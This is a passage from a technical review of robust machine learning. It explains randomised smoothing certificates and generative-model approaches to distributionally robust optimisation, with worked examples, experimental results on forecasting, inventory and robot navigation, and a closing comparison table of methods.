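If the same curvature bound holds for all weights, the lowest value of the penalised objective is within order r² of the lowest worst-case risk. ReLU networks don't meet this condition, and even for networks that do, training may not find the lowest value.

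### Averaging predictions under noise

Log-mean-exp and the noise-smoothed training surrogate both average losses during training, whereas randomised smoothing averages predictions after training. It makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common label. It then certifies a radius within which no perturbation can change that label.

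Yang and colleagues trace the method to Lecuyer and colleagues, who derived a certificate from differential privacy. Cohen and colleagues later obtained a larger radius from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to distinguish two distributions. Let p be the probability that the network returns the leading label under noise, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If p is above one half,

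certified radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

The noisy inputs that receive the leading label have total probability p when the noise is centred on the original input. A perturbation δ moves the centre, and this probability falls the most if these inputs form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Even then, the new probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius.

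With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the probability to no less than 0.87. But an attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally can change each by only about 2.7/255 within this radius. The usual benchmark allows changes of 8/255 per value, which corresponds to a length of up to 1.74.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates a lower bound from random draws. If 1,000 draws all give the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 2.46σ. If 100,000 draws all give the same label, the radius is 3.81σ. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the image harder to recognise and so tends to lower p.

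The certificate holds for any network, including one with ReLUs, and needs no search for perturbations, but it applies only to predictions made with the noise. Yang and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show that the predicted label is correct, and that certificates for single inputs don't directly measure performance over a distribution. Counting the test images that are both correctly classified and certified addresses both points.

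A count of correct, certified images also limits what an adversary with a shared budget can do. Suppose 80% of test images are correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. By the 100-example calculation in the first section, an adversary limited to an average movement of 0.1 can move at most 20% of the images that far, so accuracy stays at or above 60%. If the root-mean-square movement is limited to 0.1 instead, the adversary can move at most 4% that far, and accuracy stays at or above 76%. The SmoothAdv accuracies in an earlier table can't be used this way because they come from PGD attacks, not certificates.

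### Learning to generate the worst distribution

Gradient penalties and randomised smoothing allow any small movement of the input, however unrealistic the result. A generative model can instead propose data that resemble the training set. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, let the adversary choose the weights ϑ of such a model:

minimise over θ: max over ϑ of E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from the generator and J(ϑ) ≤ ρ

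Here J is the reconstruction loss, which measures how well the generator reproduces the original data. The method, GAS-DRO, mainly uses diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

A bound on J also bounds the KL divergence between the data distribution P₀ and the generator's distribution, up to terms that don't depend on ϑ. This is the reversed KL divergence, so the generator can produce points outside the training data. On its own, the bound would restrict the generator only loosely, since moving 10% of the probability to completely unrealistic points adds only −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105 to the divergence. The realism of the adversary's data therefore depends largely on what the generator can produce.

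The algorithm penalises the generator when J exceeds ρ and reduces the penalty otherwise. It trains the generator with policy gradients, a reinforcement-learning technique that makes samples with high loss more likely, and then trains the predictor on newly generated data. For smooth losses, convex or not, Wen and Yang prove that the predictor approaches a nearly stationary point of the worst-case objective, up to errors from the inner search and from using a finite number of generated examples. Their bound on the inner error shrinks like the inverse square root of the number of inner steps. The theorem as stated doesn't show how gradient steps would avoid poor local maxima in the generator's weights.

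A model that forecasts the carbon intensity of electricity was trained on 438 sequences from California and tested on 14 datasets from other years and regions. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over those datasets.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0450 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 |
| Standard training with generated data | 0.0271 |
| DRAGEN (Wasserstein ball in a generator's latent space) | 0.0230 |
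| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 |

Generated data alone reduced the error by 40%, and the adversary reduced the remaining error by 40%. The control with generated data alone makes the result more convincing, although the task is small.

*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the corrected Sinkhorn distance described in an earlier section. The method starts from any fixed generator that can produce samples, even if its internal workings are unavailable. A second, trainable generator serves as the adversary and must stay within a chosen distance of the first. This constraint applies to the specific situation in which a decision is made, such as today's demand history, rather than to an average over all situations.

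Their convergence theorem requires a convex loss and an inner search that finds a global maximum at every step. Its bound contains the term 2K√(ρ + ω·log M), where M is the number of generated samples and K is an upper bound on the loss's slope. They say this term doesn't shrink with more steps. With ω = 0.01 and M = 100, it is about 0.43K even as ρ approaches zero.

The experiments optimise decisions instead of network weights. The 60% reduction in inventory regret mentioned earlier comes from a simulated task, where regret (the extra cost over the best possible policy) in rare situations was 22.6 with the original generator, 15.9 with GAS-DRO and 9.0 with the new method. On real retail data, the new method reduced the average cost by only 2%, from 1,230 to 1,203. GAS-DRO raised it to 1,712 by ordering too much, so its forecasting results may not carry over to other tasks.

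In 200 robot-navigation tasks, the new method reduced collisions from 22 to 11 and near misses from 106 to 55, but the robot reached its goal 195 times instead of 200. KL reweighting resulted in 14 collisions, only three more than the new method. Perturbing the generated pedestrian paths directly within a Wasserstein ball led to 34 collisions, and the robot reached its goal only 142 times. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the perturbed paths no longer resembling real pedestrian movement.

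### Requirements and guarantees

| Method | Information needed | Shift covered | Guarantee | Computation compared with ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | Any change in group proportions | Convergence for convex losses | Within 5% for the same number of epochs |
| Gradient penalty | A radius | Small movements of inputs | Within order r² of the worst-case risk if curvature is bounded | About twice as many quantities per layer |
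| Randomised smoothing | A noise level | Perturbations of one input within the certified radius | Unchanged label, at a chosen confidence level | Often thousands of network runs per certified input |
| GAS-DRO | Training data and a suitable generator | Distributions the generator can produce within a limit on reconstruction loss | Nearly stationary point if the inner search succeeds | Repeated generator training and sampling |
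| Generative DRO with a Sinkhorn limit | Samples from a fixed generator and a second, trainable one | Distributions the second generator can produce near the first | Bounded error for convex decisions if the inner search succeeds | Generator training for each decision |
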